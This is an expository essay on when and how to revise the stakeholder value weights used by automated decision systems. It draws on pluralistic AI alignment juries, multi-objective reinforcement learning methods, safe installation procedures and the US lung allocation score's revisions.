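If a survey costs £60,000 and a is £300 per month squared, the monthly loss is £300 after one month, £600 after two, and so on. The best interval between surveys is √400, or 20 months, and the surveys and losses together cost an average of £6,000 a month.

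Steady drift in one direction leads to a different formula. The distance now grows in proportion to time, so the loss grows with the square of time, to bt² per month. The average cost becomes c/T + bT²/3, which is lowest at

T = ∛(3c/(2b)).

If b is £15, the monthly loss after 20 months is £6,000, the same as under random drift, and the best interval is about 18 months. With these numbers, the two kinds of drift lead to similar intervals, but the consequences of delaying a survey are very different.

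| Months between surveys | Monthly cost, random drift | Monthly cost, steady drift |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | £7,500 | £6,500 |
| 20 | £6,000 | £5,000 |
| 30 | £6,500 | £6,500 |
| 40 | £7,500 | £9,500 |
| 60 | £10,000 | £19,000 |

Both formulas follow from a more general rule, which is to ask again when this month's expected loss reaches the average monthly cost of the whole scheme. The rule holds whenever the loss grows with time. In the example, the threshold under random drift is £6,000.

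Nobody knows a or b in advance, so a city would have to start with a guess, but the cost is not very sensitive to the interval. If random drift is four times as expensive as the city assumed, the best interval is 10 months instead of 20, and using 20 raises the cost by only 25%. Each new survey provides some evidence for a better estimate, once the analyst has allowed for sampling error.

Random sampling error adds the same expected loss to every month, so it doesn't change the best interval between surveys under random drift. A delay between asking and installing the new weights doesn't change it either, but can be expensive. NICE made the new health values a priority in February 2025 and adopted them 18 months later. If the city took 18 months to install each new set of weights, it would lose an extra £5,400 a month however often it asked. It might save more by shortening the delay than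 by surveying more often.

If a system will be replaced soon, it may be best not to survey again. Suppose the city plans to replace its system after L months. Without another survey, the losses under random drift total aL²/2. A survey halfway through cuts them to aL²/4, which is worth the cost only if L is longer than 2√(c/a), or about 28 months in the example.

None of these formulas suits a city choosing among three policies, because its loss stays at zero until the weights cross a threshold. The city should instead estimate how soon the weights could plausibly drift that far. If random drift typically moves 0.005 of weight between equity and sustainability each month, its standard deviation after 19 months is 0.022. The threshold of 0.044 is two standard deviations away, so the chance of being past it at that point is about 2%. After three years the chance is about 7%.

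### When to let events decide

A trigger can do better than fixed dates because it avoids surveys when little has changed. Suppose a single trade-off drifts at random, and the city can see exactly how far it has moved at no cost. With the best trigger, the average cost falls to c/M + aM/6, where M is the average number of months between surveys. The loss term is a third of what it was with fixed dates because the city asks early when its weights have strayed far and waits when they haven't.

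With the same £60,000 and £300, M is about 35 months and the average cost is about £3,460 a month, compared with £6,000 for fixed dates. The difference, roughly £2,540, is the most the city should spend on monitoring each month. Real monitoring is far from perfect, so the right budget is smaller.

Triggers also give influence to those who can set them off. Owners who appeal often could trigger a survey soon after a rent dispute has angered them, while tenants who rarely appeal would have to wait. Fixed dates avoid this problem. NICE uses them for one step of its process, accepting proposals for changes to its methods during a two-month window that opens each June, so a campaign can't choose when to apply.

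For most operators, it makes sense to combine a regular schedule with an alarm. The city could run the survey at least every 24 months, sooner if an alarm goes off, but no more than once in any 12 months. In the example with random drift, a 24-month interval costs less than 2% more than the ideal 20-month interval, and it fits the city's budget cycle. The 12-month minimum limits how much an organised group can gain by complaining.

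### Rolling recruitment in Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment

Recruiting a few people every month removes the need to choose a date for asking stakeholders again. Freedman develops this idea, called Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment, for AI systems whose decisions affect people with different values. The method separates what takes a lot of effort to learn from what takes little effort to update.

Learning a set of reward bases takes the most work. Each basis is a function that scores possible outputs, much as each of the city's objectives scores policies, but a program learns the bases from data. A large group of people first compares pairs of outputs. The program then finds a small number of bases, and a weight vector for each person, that together best explain the choices under the Bradley–Terry model. The learned bases need not correspond to anything with a name, such as equity.

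When the system must make a decision, a language model proposes several candidates, a "jury" of the fitted individual models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. The vote uses only the order in which each model ranks the candidates. Doubling all of someone's weights doesn't change that order, so the neighbour whose coefficients are twice as large as the resident's has no more influence than she does. Averaging their coefficients would give him twice as much.

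Later, the operator asks a new group of people a few of the original questions. The bases stay fixed, and the program fits only the new participants' weights, using logistic regression with a penalty on very large values. This requires few answers. Freedman cites earlier research in which ten comparisons were enough to infer a person's weights.

In a sliding-window jury, the operator repeats this at regular intervals. N new jurors join at each time step, and each juror leaves after ω steps, the length of the window. If the city recruited 20 people a month with a window of 12 months, its jury would always have 240 members, and no answer would be more than a year old.

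How far can such a jury be from the current population? Freedman measures the distance by imagining that people's preferences move until one population matches the other, and taking the smallest average distance that they would have to travel. If the population moves by at most δ in each step, then

tracking error ≤ estimation error + sampling error + (ω − 1)δ/2.

Estimation error is the average distance between jurors' fitted preferences and their true ones. Sampling error arises because a limited number of jurors can't represent everyone. The last term, staleness, comes from jurors whose answers are old.

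The proof inserts two imaginary populations between the jury and today's public. The first is the same jurors with their true preferences, and the second is the average of the whole population over the window. By the triangle inequality, the distance from the jury to today's public can't exceed the sum of the three steps between them.

The first step is at most the average estimation error, because its length is that of the shortest way to make it, and pairing each juror's fitted preferences with their true ones is one way. The second step is the sampling error by definition. The third step is the error from staleness. The population j periods ago is at most jδ away from today's, and averaging these bounds from 0 to (ω − 1)δ gives (ω − 1)δ/2. With a window of 12 months and drift of at most 0.01 a month, staleness adds at most 0.055.

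A longer window increases staleness but reduces sampling error, so an intermediate length is best. For example, suppose the city recruits 20 people a month, individual weights on sustainability have a standard deviation of 0.20, and the average weight rises steadily by 0.002 a month. The last column combines the two errors as the square root of the sum of their squares.

| Window | Jurors | Sampling error | Staleness | Combined |
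|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 100 | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.020 |
| 10 months | 200 | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.017 |
| 20 months | 400 | 0.010 | 0.019 | 0.021 |
| 40 months | 800 | 0.007 | 0.039 | 0.040 |

The 10-month window is the best of these. The 40-month window includes eight times as many people as the 5-month window but has twice the error.

Representing the whole range of opinion takes many more people than estimating an average. Halving the sampling error of an average takes four times as many respondents. For the full distribution of preferences over six bases, halving the error would require more than 32 times as many jurors at the convergence rate Freedman cites. Freedman expects this rate to apply to the sliding-window jury but doesn't prove it.

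An operator would also struggle to supply δ, the limit on how far the whole distribution of preferences can move in any single step. Valuations repeated years apart, like those in China and Singapore, can show only how far average answers moved between two dates. Even a correct δ covers only changes that the fixed bases can express. The bound applies whatever changed people's preferences, even if it was the system itself.

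Freedman's experiment illustrates the procedure but does not test the theorem. It uses six hand-made bases for care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity, and invented people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. A language model writes answers to questions on subjects such as blasphemy and divorce, and the invented people compare the answers. The program fits the people's weights from the comparisons, and the fitted models then rank answers to new questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. The models order 86% to 91% of pairs as the true weights do.

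Juries of 30 people from a single century chose the same answer under all four voting rules in seven of nine cases. Juries drawn equally from the three centuries did so on only one of the three questions.

The mixed juries' most frequent winner differed from that of the 21st-century juries on all three questions, under every voting rule. Two thirds of the mixed juries' members came from earlier centuries, so these results also illustrate the risk of keeping a window open far too long.

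These results come from preferences that Freedman specified by hand, on three questions, with the correct bases known from the start. A real system would have to learn its bases and might get them wrong. The experiment also doesn't test a sliding window on preferences that change gradually. Until someone does that with real people, the theorem is better evidence for the design than the experiment.

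### Whom to ask

New participants in Freedman's procedure are newly recruited, but they need not be new residents. A jury made up of people who had just moved to the city would reflect the newcomers' priorities and ignore everyone else's. Each month's recruits should represent the whole current population, with newcomers in proportion to their numbers.

Asking the original respondents again can help show whether they have changed their minds, but they shouldn't set the new weights alone. Some have moved away and no longer live with the results. Taking part may also have changed the others' views, as it may have in the planning workshops that Kuller and colleagues studied.

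Deciding who counts as the population can matter more than any drift, because it can change which policy wins even when nobody has changed their mind. Suppose commuters use the city's service but live outside the city, and their average weights for equity, autonomy and sustainability are (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). If the city includes them and they make up a fifth of all users, the official weights move from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.46, 0.3, 0.24), and policy A still beats B by 0.2 points. If they make up a quarter, the weights become (0.45, 0.3, 0.25) and B wins.

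A good argument for including the commuters is that they live with the consequences but can't vote in the city's elections. Residents can answer that they pay for the service. The city should decide before it sees the new weights. If it includes the commuters, it should publish the results of the first wider survey both with and without them. Otherwise people will mistake the effect of adding commuters for a change in stakeholders' priorities.

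Whom to ask is a harder question in health. NICE requires values from a representative sample of the public, not from patients. The public pays for the health service, and anyone may need it. But NICE's equality assessment lists people with multiple sclerosis, Duchenne muscular dystrophy and ulcerative colitis among those the new values may disadvantage. People with these conditions are a small part of any representative sample, and most of the people judging their condition have never had it.

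NICE involved representatives of patients and the public in designing, carrying out and interpreting the study, but gave them no extra say over the values. That division is reasonable where a service must apply one set of weights to everyone. A separate sample of the people most affected would also be useful, because it would show how far their weights differ from the public's. The decision makers could then knowingly accept the difference or protect the group with a separate rule.

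Some affected people can't answer. The five-level EQ-5D is meant for adults, and NICE doesn't recommend any particular measure for children. A city that asks parents to answer for their children should record those answers separately, since what parents want for their children may not match what the children would say.

### What to keep the same and what the list leaves out

Besides the anchor questions and scales, the city should keep the same rule for combining answers, the same way of recruiting people and the same treatment of incomplete questionnaires. Switching from averaging to voting, for instance, could change the chosen policy even if nobody's answers changed.

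When the old method is worse and the city wants to replace it, as NICE did, it can give the old questionnaire to a randomly chosen part of the new sample. Comparing the old questionnaire's results across years shows how much the public has changed, and comparing the two questionnaires in the same year shows the effect of the method. This costs extra, but without it the city will be unsure how much of any difference is due to the method, as is anyone who uses the new health values to learn how British priorities have changed.

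Repeating the old questions also repeats their omissions. Freedman notes that the questions reused with new participants must capture the dimensions along which values have changed. If the questions leave out a new concern, such as noise in the invented city, it will not appear in the answers. Freedman's theorem defines each person's true preferences as the closest match that the fixed bases allow, so the tracking error could be zero even if the jury ignored something that everyone cared about.

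Choices between real, named policies can reveal the omission, because people know things about them that the questionnaire leaves out. Take the resident whose weights imply a 55% chance of choosing policy A over B and a 70% chance of choosing A over C. Suppose she moves a fifth of her weight to noise, taking it proportionally from the other objectives, and B is 40 points quieter than A or C. Her chance of choosing A over C falls only to 66%, but her chance of choosing A over B falls to 35%. Prediction errors concentrated in comparisons with the quieter policy suggest a missing objective, because both chances would have moved towards 50% if she had only become less decisive.

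Objections to individual decisions are another source of evidence about whether to ask again. *A new value set, an old question* (2026) examines cases in which companies asked NICE to accept quality-of-life measures other than the EQ-5D questionnaire. Of nine explicit arguments that the EQ-5D was inappropriate, two concerned an aspect of health that it omits. Those arguments generally succeeded, although their supporting evidence rarely met the requirements in NICE's manual. The other seven claimed that the questionnaire was too insensitive or gave implausible results, and the claims of insensitivity had mixed success.

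Granting an exception solves the problem for one medicine but doesn't change the questionnaire, so an operator should record each exception and the reason for it. If many residents appeal because of noise, the city has grounds to measure noise and include it in the next survey. Ending the survey with an open question about what else mattered to people as they chose adds almost no work, and it also reaches residents who never appeal.

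## Putting revised weights into service

Suppose a new survey in the invented city produces weights of 0.4 for equity, 0.3 for autonomy and 0.3 for sustainability. The city's earlier calculations show that policy B is best under those weights, so it can replace policy A with B. Installing new weights is harder in a system that learned its behaviour by trial and error, such as a program that settles thousands of requests. That program learned which decisions earn a high score under the old weights, and editing the weights in a settings file doesn't change what it learned.

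### Retraining, stored policies and weights as an input

The most direct way to apply revised weights is to retrain the system. A fixed set of weights combines the separate rewards into a single reward, so engineers can use any standard reinforcement learning method. But every revision requires a full training run, and the old weights stay in force until it ends. Training is also partly random, so the new version may treat some cases differently for reasons unrelated to the weights.

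*Dynamic Preferences in Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Natarajan and Tadepalli, 2005) proposes storing a limited number of policies instead. Although there are infinitely many weight vectors, a few policies may cover them well, as happened in the paper's two test problems, one of them network routing. The program stores each policy with its value vector v. When the weights change to w′, it picks the stored policy with the highest w′ · v and continues training from there. The operator has to train and maintain every policy, and the method fails if the collection has a gap or the value vectors are out of date. If the city had stored only A and C, it would pick C under the new weights and score two points lower than with B.

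Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2018) point out in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* that there is often too little time to learn a complete set of policies in advance. They trained one neural network that takes the weights as an input. For each possible action, the network predicts the result on every objective, and the system takes the action with the highest weighted total. Such a network can forget how to act under weights it hasn't used recently. To prevent this, they trained it on each piece of experience under both the current weights and a randomly chosen earlier set. They also stored past episodes with varied outcomes so that recent experience didn't crowd out the rest.

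In tests, the network controlled a simulated mine cart that collects two ores, burns fuel and faces changing prices. It adapted quickly to rare, abrupt changes in the weights and also learned the best policies when the weights changed regularly. None of the rival methods did both.

*Robust Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Preferences* (Buet-Golfouse and Pahwa, 2023) treats how preferences change as part of the learning problem. *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (2026) applies a weight-conditioned policy, which takes the weights as an input, to energy use and emissions in heavy-duty powertrains. One training run produced workable trade-offs for 32 weight vectors and took the same amount of computation as a run with fixed weights.

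*PROMO* (Mousa, Rachman and colleagues, 2026) compared several approaches on a simulated four-legged robot that has to follow commands, stay stable and save energy. Its weight-conditioned policy fell in 8.4% of runs, compared with 12.6% for specialist policies trained separately and 26.6% for a stored set of policies from another method. The weight-conditioned policy beat the specialists at following commands and saving energy but not at stability. The methods differed in other ways, so the figures don't prove that stored sets are inherently less reliable.

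| Route | Main cost | Speed of a change | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | A training run for every revision | Slow | Unrelated changes in behaviour |
| Stored policies | Training and maintaining each policy | Immediate, if a good one is in the set | Gaps and outdated scores |
| Weights as an input | One broad training run | Immediate | Behaviour that ignores or distorts the weights |

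### Designing for value change

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel's *Design for value change* (2021) discusses three features that designers can build into a technology to help it cope when values change: adaptability, flexibility and robustness. Retraining makes a system adaptable because it lets engineers alter the system. Stored policies and weight inputs make it flexible because they let the operator use it differently without rebuilding it.

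A robust system works acceptably under many different weights and may need no change. If up to 0.2 of the city's weight might move from equity to the other two objectives, B could lose up to 2.5 points and A up to 9.5. A city that expected such a shift could choose B from the start and accept a score two points lower under the original weights.

Van de Poel also distinguishes several kinds of value change, and new weights address only one of them, a change in the relative importance of values. The system must be retrained to handle a new value, such as quiet streets, or a new understanding of equity, so an operator should keep the code, data and staff needed for retraining even if the system can normally change its weights in seconds.

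### Does the behaviour follow the weights?

A weight-conditioned policy may behave the same way after its weights are changed. De las Heras Molins and colleagues showed that standard measures can miss this failure. For each weight vector, one such measure, expected utility, counts the best result that the system produced under any setting. A system that wrongly delivered policy C when asked for equity and policy A when asked for sustainability would still get full marks, because both policies appear in its results.

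In their test on a team battle game, a program that ignored the weights had an expected utility of 2.31, compared with 1.69 for one that took them as an input. They therefore ran the weight-conditioned program at 30 weight vectors in each of three games and calculated the rank correlation between each objective's weight and its result. A value of 1 means more weight always brought a better result, and a negative value means more weight tended to bring a worse one.

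| Game | Correlation for each objective |
|---|---|
| Tetris | Combos 0.87, dropping pieces 0.73, rotating pieces 0.70 |
| Team battle | Experience 0.74, deaths 0.52, towers 0.06 |
| Snake | Deaths 0.96, food −0.16, corpses −0.66 |

An average across objectives would hide the failures in Snake, where the program responded almost perfectly to one weight and in the wrong direction to another. De las Heras Molins and colleagues suggest that the design of the rewards, the training or the game itself may have caused these failures.

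A low correlation isn't always a fault. As weight moves from equity to sustainability in the city, the best policy changes from A to B to C, and the autonomy score goes from 50 to 60 to 55 although autonomy's weight never changes. A more exact test follows from what it means for a policy to be best. Let v be the results under weights w, and v′ the results under w′. If the system chose correctly both times, then

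w′ · v′ ≥ w′ · v and w · v ≥ w · v′.

Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives

(w′ − w) · (v′ − v) ≥ 0.

A negative value proves that at least one of the two behaviours is wrong for its weights. When 0.1 of the weight moves from equity to sustainability and the city replaces A with B, the value is 4.5. If a learned system instead raised equity by 5 points and lowered sustainability by 5, the value would be −1. A system whose behaviour doesn't change with its weights scores zero and passes, so the operator should also compare the system's behaviour with that of a policy trained separately for the new weights. Because results vary, both tests need averages over many runs.

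A system can also respond to its weights but apply them in the wrong proportions. Engineers often divide each objective's results by their typical spread so that no objective dominates training. If the spreads are 10 points for equity, 10 for autonomy and 30 for sustainability, applying the city's original weights of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) after that division is equivalent to using about (0.58, 0.35, 0.08) on the original scales. *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* shows that when the spreads differ, this practice preserves the intended weights only if all the weight is on one objective. Applying the weights first and then rescaling the total avoids the distortion.

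### Training that narrows the range of trade-offs

Some training methods produce a system that performs well under only a small share of the possible weights. Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, studied a technique that relabels past experience so it can be reused. Suppose a simulated one-legged robot must balance speed against energy use but falls after a few steps. The technique replaces the weights the robot was given with the trade-off it actually achieved, then trains on the episode as if that trade-off had been requested. After many such episodes, the system has learned mainly about the trade-offs it happened to achieve.

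Bonin and colleagues tried four algorithms on nine simulated tasks. Relabelling harmed 19 of the 36 combinations, improved one and had no clear effect on the other 16. They call a weight vector abandoned if the system achieves less than 90% of the utility it would have reached without relabelling. In the harmed combinations, the system abandoned an average of 69% of the possible weight vectors.

Training error was of little use for detecting harm. In 34 of the 36 combinations, it was smaller on the relabelled experience than on the original. The number of distinct trade-offs a system offered was also a poor guide, because one badly harmed system kept its variety of trade-offs while performing worse everywhere.

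A simple repair, blending 75% of the requested weights with 25% of the achieved trade-off, reduced the abandoned share to 6% and returned 16 of the 19 harmed combinations to normal. These results come from simulated control tasks with two or three objectives, so the size of the problem in a public service is unknown. But an operator who tests only today's weights could miss the damage until the next revision. The acceptance tests should therefore cover every weight vector that the city might plausibly install.

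### Letting users' reactions choose the policy

*Adaptive Alignment* (Harland, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) proposes changing policies without asking people for new weights. The system first learns a set of policies for different trade-offs and starts with the one most likely to suit the user. After each interaction, it interprets the user's reaction, such as a facial expression, and selects another policy if the current one seems to fit badly. It can switch directly to the policy that looks best or move one step at a time through neighbouring trade-offs. Small steps may seem more stable to the user, but large changes take longer.

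In one of their example formulas, the change in the preference for objective i is

Δᵢ = αᵢ × reaction × (observed resultᵢ − ideal resultᵢ) − τᵢ,

where αᵢ sets the size of the adjustment and τᵢ is a threshold. A bad reaction counts as negative, so if the result on an objective was also below the ideal, the product is positive and that objective gains importance. Taken literally, though, the formula subtracts the threshold even when the user doesn't react at all, so every preference would slowly fall. An implementation should use the threshold only to block small changes.

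The paper presents a framework but reports no experiments. The later robot studies tested only part of the idea, because the experimenters supplied the weights themselves rather than inferring them from anyone's reactions. In 2025, Masters and colleagues still listed as an open research question how to adapt to changing preferences over several objectives without costly retraining.

The proposal suits a personal assistant better than a citywide system. An assistant can store a separate profile for each user, but a citywide policy would be shaped by whichever people's reactions the system observed. Harland and colleagues also acknowledge that the system can correct itself only after it has behaved badly, so people may need an explanation and some remedy for the harm.

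### Why robot demonstrations are weak evidence for public services

Robots and game-playing programs can switch to new objective weights while running. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance* (Leng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation in which a humanoid robot's weights changed every four seconds during a 12-second run. The robot's behaviour shifted accordingly between following its speed command and yielding to an outside force. De las Heras Molins and colleagues changed the weights halfway through a game of Tetris, and after a short delay the program began rotating pieces much more often.

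Mousa and colleagues tested their policy on a physical robot, with four sets of weights and five trials per condition. They held the weights constant within each run, so the trials did not test changing them while the robot was moving. Putting most weight on efficiency reduced energy use per metre by 11% to 30% compared with equal weights.

Putting most weight on following commands reduced the robot's position error by 24% to 39% but increased its velocity error by 11%, 72% and 32% in the three test conditions. Velocity error rose even though the training reward for this objective measured velocity and turning rate, not position. Mousa and colleagues attribute this to more aggressive corrections. Someone who checked only the position error would have concluded that the new weights worked as intended.

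In a public service, such a mistake would be harder to notice and undo. Researchers can measure a robot's energy use within seconds and repeat a failed trial, but a city may need years to learn whether a new policy treats tenants fairly. A tenant who lost her home because of the new weights doesn't get it back when the city restores the old ones. People may also make commitments based on a city's current weights, such as signing a lease or insulating a building.

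Mousa and colleagues kept the requirements for a workable gait, such as regular foot contact, outside the adjustable weights. In difficult tests, this design had a fall rate of 6%, compared with up to 21.8% for alternative designs. A city should likewise keep its legal duties and strict rules out of the weight vector, so that no one can trade them away by revising the weights.

### An installation procedure

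1. **Test the behaviour.** The operator runs the new version with the old weights, the new ones and several in between. If the old weights no longer reproduce the old decisions, something else has changed too. The results should satisfy the inequality above and every strict rule.
2. **Run both versions side by side.** The old version keeps making the real decisions while the new one records what it would have decided.
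3. **List who gains and who loses.** The list should count individual changes as well as averages.
4. **Require a minimum improvement.** The city sets the margin before it sees the survey results.
5. **Record the version.** The record contains the weights, scales, questionnaire, sample, test results and names of those who approved the change. Every decision carries its version number.
6. **Keep a way back.** The old version stays ready to run, and staff practise restoring it. The city decides in advance which events would trigger a return, such as a broken rule or a sharp rise in overrides.

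Suppose the city compares the two versions on 1,000 requests.

| Group | Requests | Newly approved | Newly refused | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants | 500 | 10 | 24 | −14 |
| Owners | 500 | 30 | 6 | +24 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 40 | 30 | +10 |

A report that approvals rose by 10 would be true but would hide the 70 changed decisions and the tenants' overall loss. An average can also hide one group's loss under a single citywide policy. If tenants and owners each move 0.1 of their weight from equity to sustainability, replacing A with B raises the average score by 2.5 points, but owners gain 5.5 points while tenants lose 0.5. The city may still switch, but it should know about the tenants' loss first.

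A side-by-side run can't show how residents will respond, because they may change their requests once they know the new rules. Trying the new version in one district first would provide some evidence.

The minimum improvement keeps the city from switching back and forth because of survey error. Suppose A and B are tied under the residents' true weights. Without this minimum, each new survey has an even chance of making the city change policy. If the only uncertainty is how much weight lies on sustainability instead of equity, a survey of 400 people measures B's lead with a standard error of about 0.45 points. Requiring a lead of one point cuts the chance of a needless switch to about 1%. But the city may then keep a policy up to one point worse than the alternative.

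The margin should also cover the cost of switching. If a switch costs £48,000 and each point is worth £2,000 a month, a new policy that will run for 24 months needs a lead of at least one point to recover that cost. The same margin should apply in both directions, but it still favours whichever policy is already in place.

When the best policy is far from the current one, the city can move in steps, as Harland and colleagues suggest for individual users. Suppose 0.2 of the weight has moved from equity to sustainability, making C the best policy. If the city ran B for a year first, it would score 2.5 points lower that year than under C, but equity would fall from 80 to 60 and then to 40 instead of dropping 40 points at once.

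### Who may authorise a change

No single person should be able to estimate, approve and install new weights. In the city, analysts could estimate the weights, someone independent could check them, and the elected council could approve them. Managers could install a revision themselves if it left the chosen policy and every group's results almost unchanged. A duty officer should be able to restore the last approved version alone, because waiting for a council meeting could prolong the harm from a faulty revision.

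Masters and colleagues suggest a similar division for AI systems that manage projects, in which people control the high-level objectives and the system handles daily operations. Weights are part of the objectives, so under that division the system may propose new weights but shouldn't install them.

In a "moral crumple zone", a human worker takes the blame when a complex system that others designed fails. Detailed logs can help assign responsibility fairly. A caseworker who applied the approved weights correctly shouldn't be blamed for the choice of weights. Publishing each version of the weights also lets outsiders check what changed, as they can with the US lung allocation score.

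If the council can reject new weights because it dislikes who wins, the survey is only advice, but if it must accept them, nobody who answers to voters has taken responsibility for the result. A reasonable compromise is to let the council reject a revision if the survey was flawed or the new weights would seriously harm a group. The council would have to publish its reasons and could not replace the residents' weights with its own.

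### People who relied on the old weights

A landlord who paid to insulate a building because the old weights favoured saving energy has a stronger claim to protection than someone who merely benefited from them, because she can't undo that spending. The city could honour the old terms until she has recovered the cost, or compensate her. A person who only hoped for a favourable decision needs fair notice, and anyone who has already applied should know which version of the weights will decide their case.

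Letting all old decisions stand is simpler, and NICE proposed to do so when it adopted new health values. But it keeps the old weights in use for a long time. If the city issues ten-year permits at a steady rate, 70% of the permits in force three years after a revision will still reflect the old weights. A shorter transition would spread the burden more evenly between old and new applicants.

Residents who were refused under the old weights but would have been approved under the new ones also deserve attention. Reopening every case could be expensive and could take benefits away from others who have planned around them. At a minimum, the city can use its records to find the residents it refused, explain what changed and let them reapply without a fee or waiting period.

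## The US lung allocation score: a published weight vector revised in use

Since 9 March 2023, the United States has allocated donor lungs using a published weighted sum, which its operators have already revised twice. Statistical models estimate how long each patient would live with and without a transplant, but the score itself is a formula that changes only when people edit the policy text. Revising it therefore avoids the retraining problems of a learned system, and anyone with a calculator can check how a revision changes the ranking.

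The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the policy. Its lung committee, made up of specialists and community representatives, drafts the rules, and its board of directors approves them. A federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees the network.

### How the score ranks candidates

When lungs become available, OPTN ranks the compatible candidates by score, and the highest scorer gets the first offer. The previous rules sorted candidates into 36 categories with fixed distance limits, so someone 249 nautical miles from the donor could rank ahead of a much sicker person at 251. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) describes the replacement, a weighted sum of nine attributes grouped under five goals.

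| Goal | Weight | What earns points |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | 25% | A short expected survival over the next year without a transplant |
| Post-transplant outcomes | 25% | A long expected survival in the five years after a transplant |
| Candidate biology | 15% | A blood type, height or set of antibodies that rules out many donors (5% each) |
| Patient access | 25% | Being under 18 (20%) or having donated an organ while alive (5%) |
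| Placement efficiency | 10% | A short distance between the two hospitals, for travel costs (5%) and other practical reasons (5%) |

The two survival goals have equal weights but different scales. Points for post-transplant outcomes rise in a straight line, so a candidate expected to live for half of the five years gets 12.5 of the 25. Points for waiting-list survival rise along a steep curve as expected survival gets shorter, and a candidate expected to live for half of the coming year gets only 4.2. The committee chose the curve because a day is a quarter of the remaining time for someone with four days left, but only 1% for someone with 100.

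### Where the weights came from

The committee began with two exercises that had almost opposite results. The first was to find the weights that best reproduced the old rules' rankings. For adult donors, distance accounted for 81% of the implied score, medical priority for 10%, blood type for 5% and age for 4%.

The second exercise used the analytic hierarchy process to ask people what the priorities should be. The 196 respondents favoured children, both kinds of survival, and patients whose biology makes them hard to match. They generally ranked efficiency low, except for those from the organisations that recover organs and arrange the offers. Miller and Alcorn put the respondents' weight on biology at about 40%, but they also describe a scenario that gave it 17% as one of the two closest to the respondents' weights, so the 40% is a rough figure. OPTN advertised the exercise on its website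 and by email to patients, professionals and their associations, so the respondents were volunteers and largely people already involved in transplantation.

The committee departed from the respondents' answers on biology, which it gave a weight of 15%. The exercise most clearly influenced the balance between the two survival goals. The old score gave waiting-list survival twice the weight of post-transplant survival, but the respondents preferred equal weights, and the committee chose them.

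*Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system on US lung transplantation* (Valapour, Lehr and colleagues, 2022) estimated the effects of that choice by replaying two years of data under the old rules and six versions of the new score. In the simulations, the old rules led to 435 deaths on the waiting list. With 10% of the weight on efficiency, the new score led to 260 deaths if the two survival goals had equal weights and 231 if waiting-list survival counted double. The equal weights directed more transplants to people likely to live long afterwards. The committee had to decide whether that benefit justified the additional deaths on the waiting list.

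### The blood-type correction

One aim of the new score was to help patients with blood type O, who can normally accept lungs only from type O donors. In the simulations, their transplant rate rose from 1.54 per patient-year to between 1.84 and 1.93. However, *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (Swanner, 2023) reports that their actual transplants fell from 308 in the three months before the launch to 276 in the three months after it, while transplants rose for patients with every other blood type. Type O patients made up about half of the waiting list, but their share of transplants fell from 45.8% to 35.4%.

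The simulation had ignored blood-type compatibility, so it gave type O patients lungs they could not have received. The live system screened donors correctly, but the committee had relied on the simulation's predicted gain when it decided against giving blood type more weight. The old rules had also generally put candidates with the donor's own blood type first. Once the new score dropped that preference, many type O lungs went to patients who could have accepted lungs from donors of other blood types.

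The scale made the problem worse. Blood type had a nominal weight of 5 points, but a type O patient received only 0.455 points, because the curve gave all 5 only to someone incompatible with every donor, and type O patients are compatible with about half. As with swing weights, a criterion's influence depends on the range of scores patients can receive, which for blood type was less than half a point out of 100.

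The committee left the weight for blood type at 5% but stretched the scale so that type O patients received all 5 points. This raised their advantage over type A patients from 0.41 points to 4.70, a change that could not be seen by comparing only the published percentages.

The correction took effect quickly, 76 days after OPTN's first monitoring report. The report appeared on 13 July 2023, public comment ran for two weeks from 24 August, and the new scale took effect on 27 September. In that time, researchers reran a corrected version of an older simulation, and another team re-sorted recent lists of real candidates using the proposed points.

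*Lung Continuous Distribution* (Weiss and Weibel, 2024) compares three 90-day periods. The distances come from OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase After Modified Blood Type Rating*.

| | Before the score | Original scale | Revised scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplants for type O patients | 306 | 320 | 357 |
| Type O transplants per 100 patient-years | 254.5 | 216.2 | 243.2 |
| Type O lungs going to type O patients | 86% | 77% | 89% |
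| Median distance, all patients (nautical miles) | 193 | 379 | 417 |

OPTN emphasised the 11.6% rise in type O transplants, from 320 to 357. Some of that rise would probably have happened anyway, because these transplants had already increased from 85 in the month ending 26 April to 114 in the month ending 26 September. The fall in type O lungs given to type A patients is better evidence that the new scale worked. Those patients received 70 in the 90 days before the change and 27 in the 90 days after.

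Type O patients' transplant rate was still slightly below its level under the old rules because more of them were waiting than before, though the difference is well within the statistical uncertainty. Their median wait was 53 days, compared with 52 under the old rules, while type B patients' wait had fallen from 43 days to 25. OPTN expected to revise these early figures. Its *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy* confirms that type O transplant rates rose after the correction. It also reports lower waiting-list mortality since the score's launch and unchanged survival six months after transplant.

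### The emergency change

In October 2025, the committee was still looking for ways to help type O patients, according to OPTN (2025). The board then asked it to first address allocations out of sequence, in which an organ goes to someone other than the next person on the ranked list. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) explains that HRSA had documented a rise in these allocations that correlated with the score's introduction. If hospitals and procurement organisations often bypass the list, extra points for type O patients may have little effect. The board therefore wanted lung allocation simplified before any further changes for type O patients.

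Minutes of the committee's 13 November meeting describe the problem as "multifactorial and multiorgan in nature" (OPTN, 2025). The committee considered several responses, including waiting for a strategy covering all organs and running a short trial of a higher weight on efficiency.

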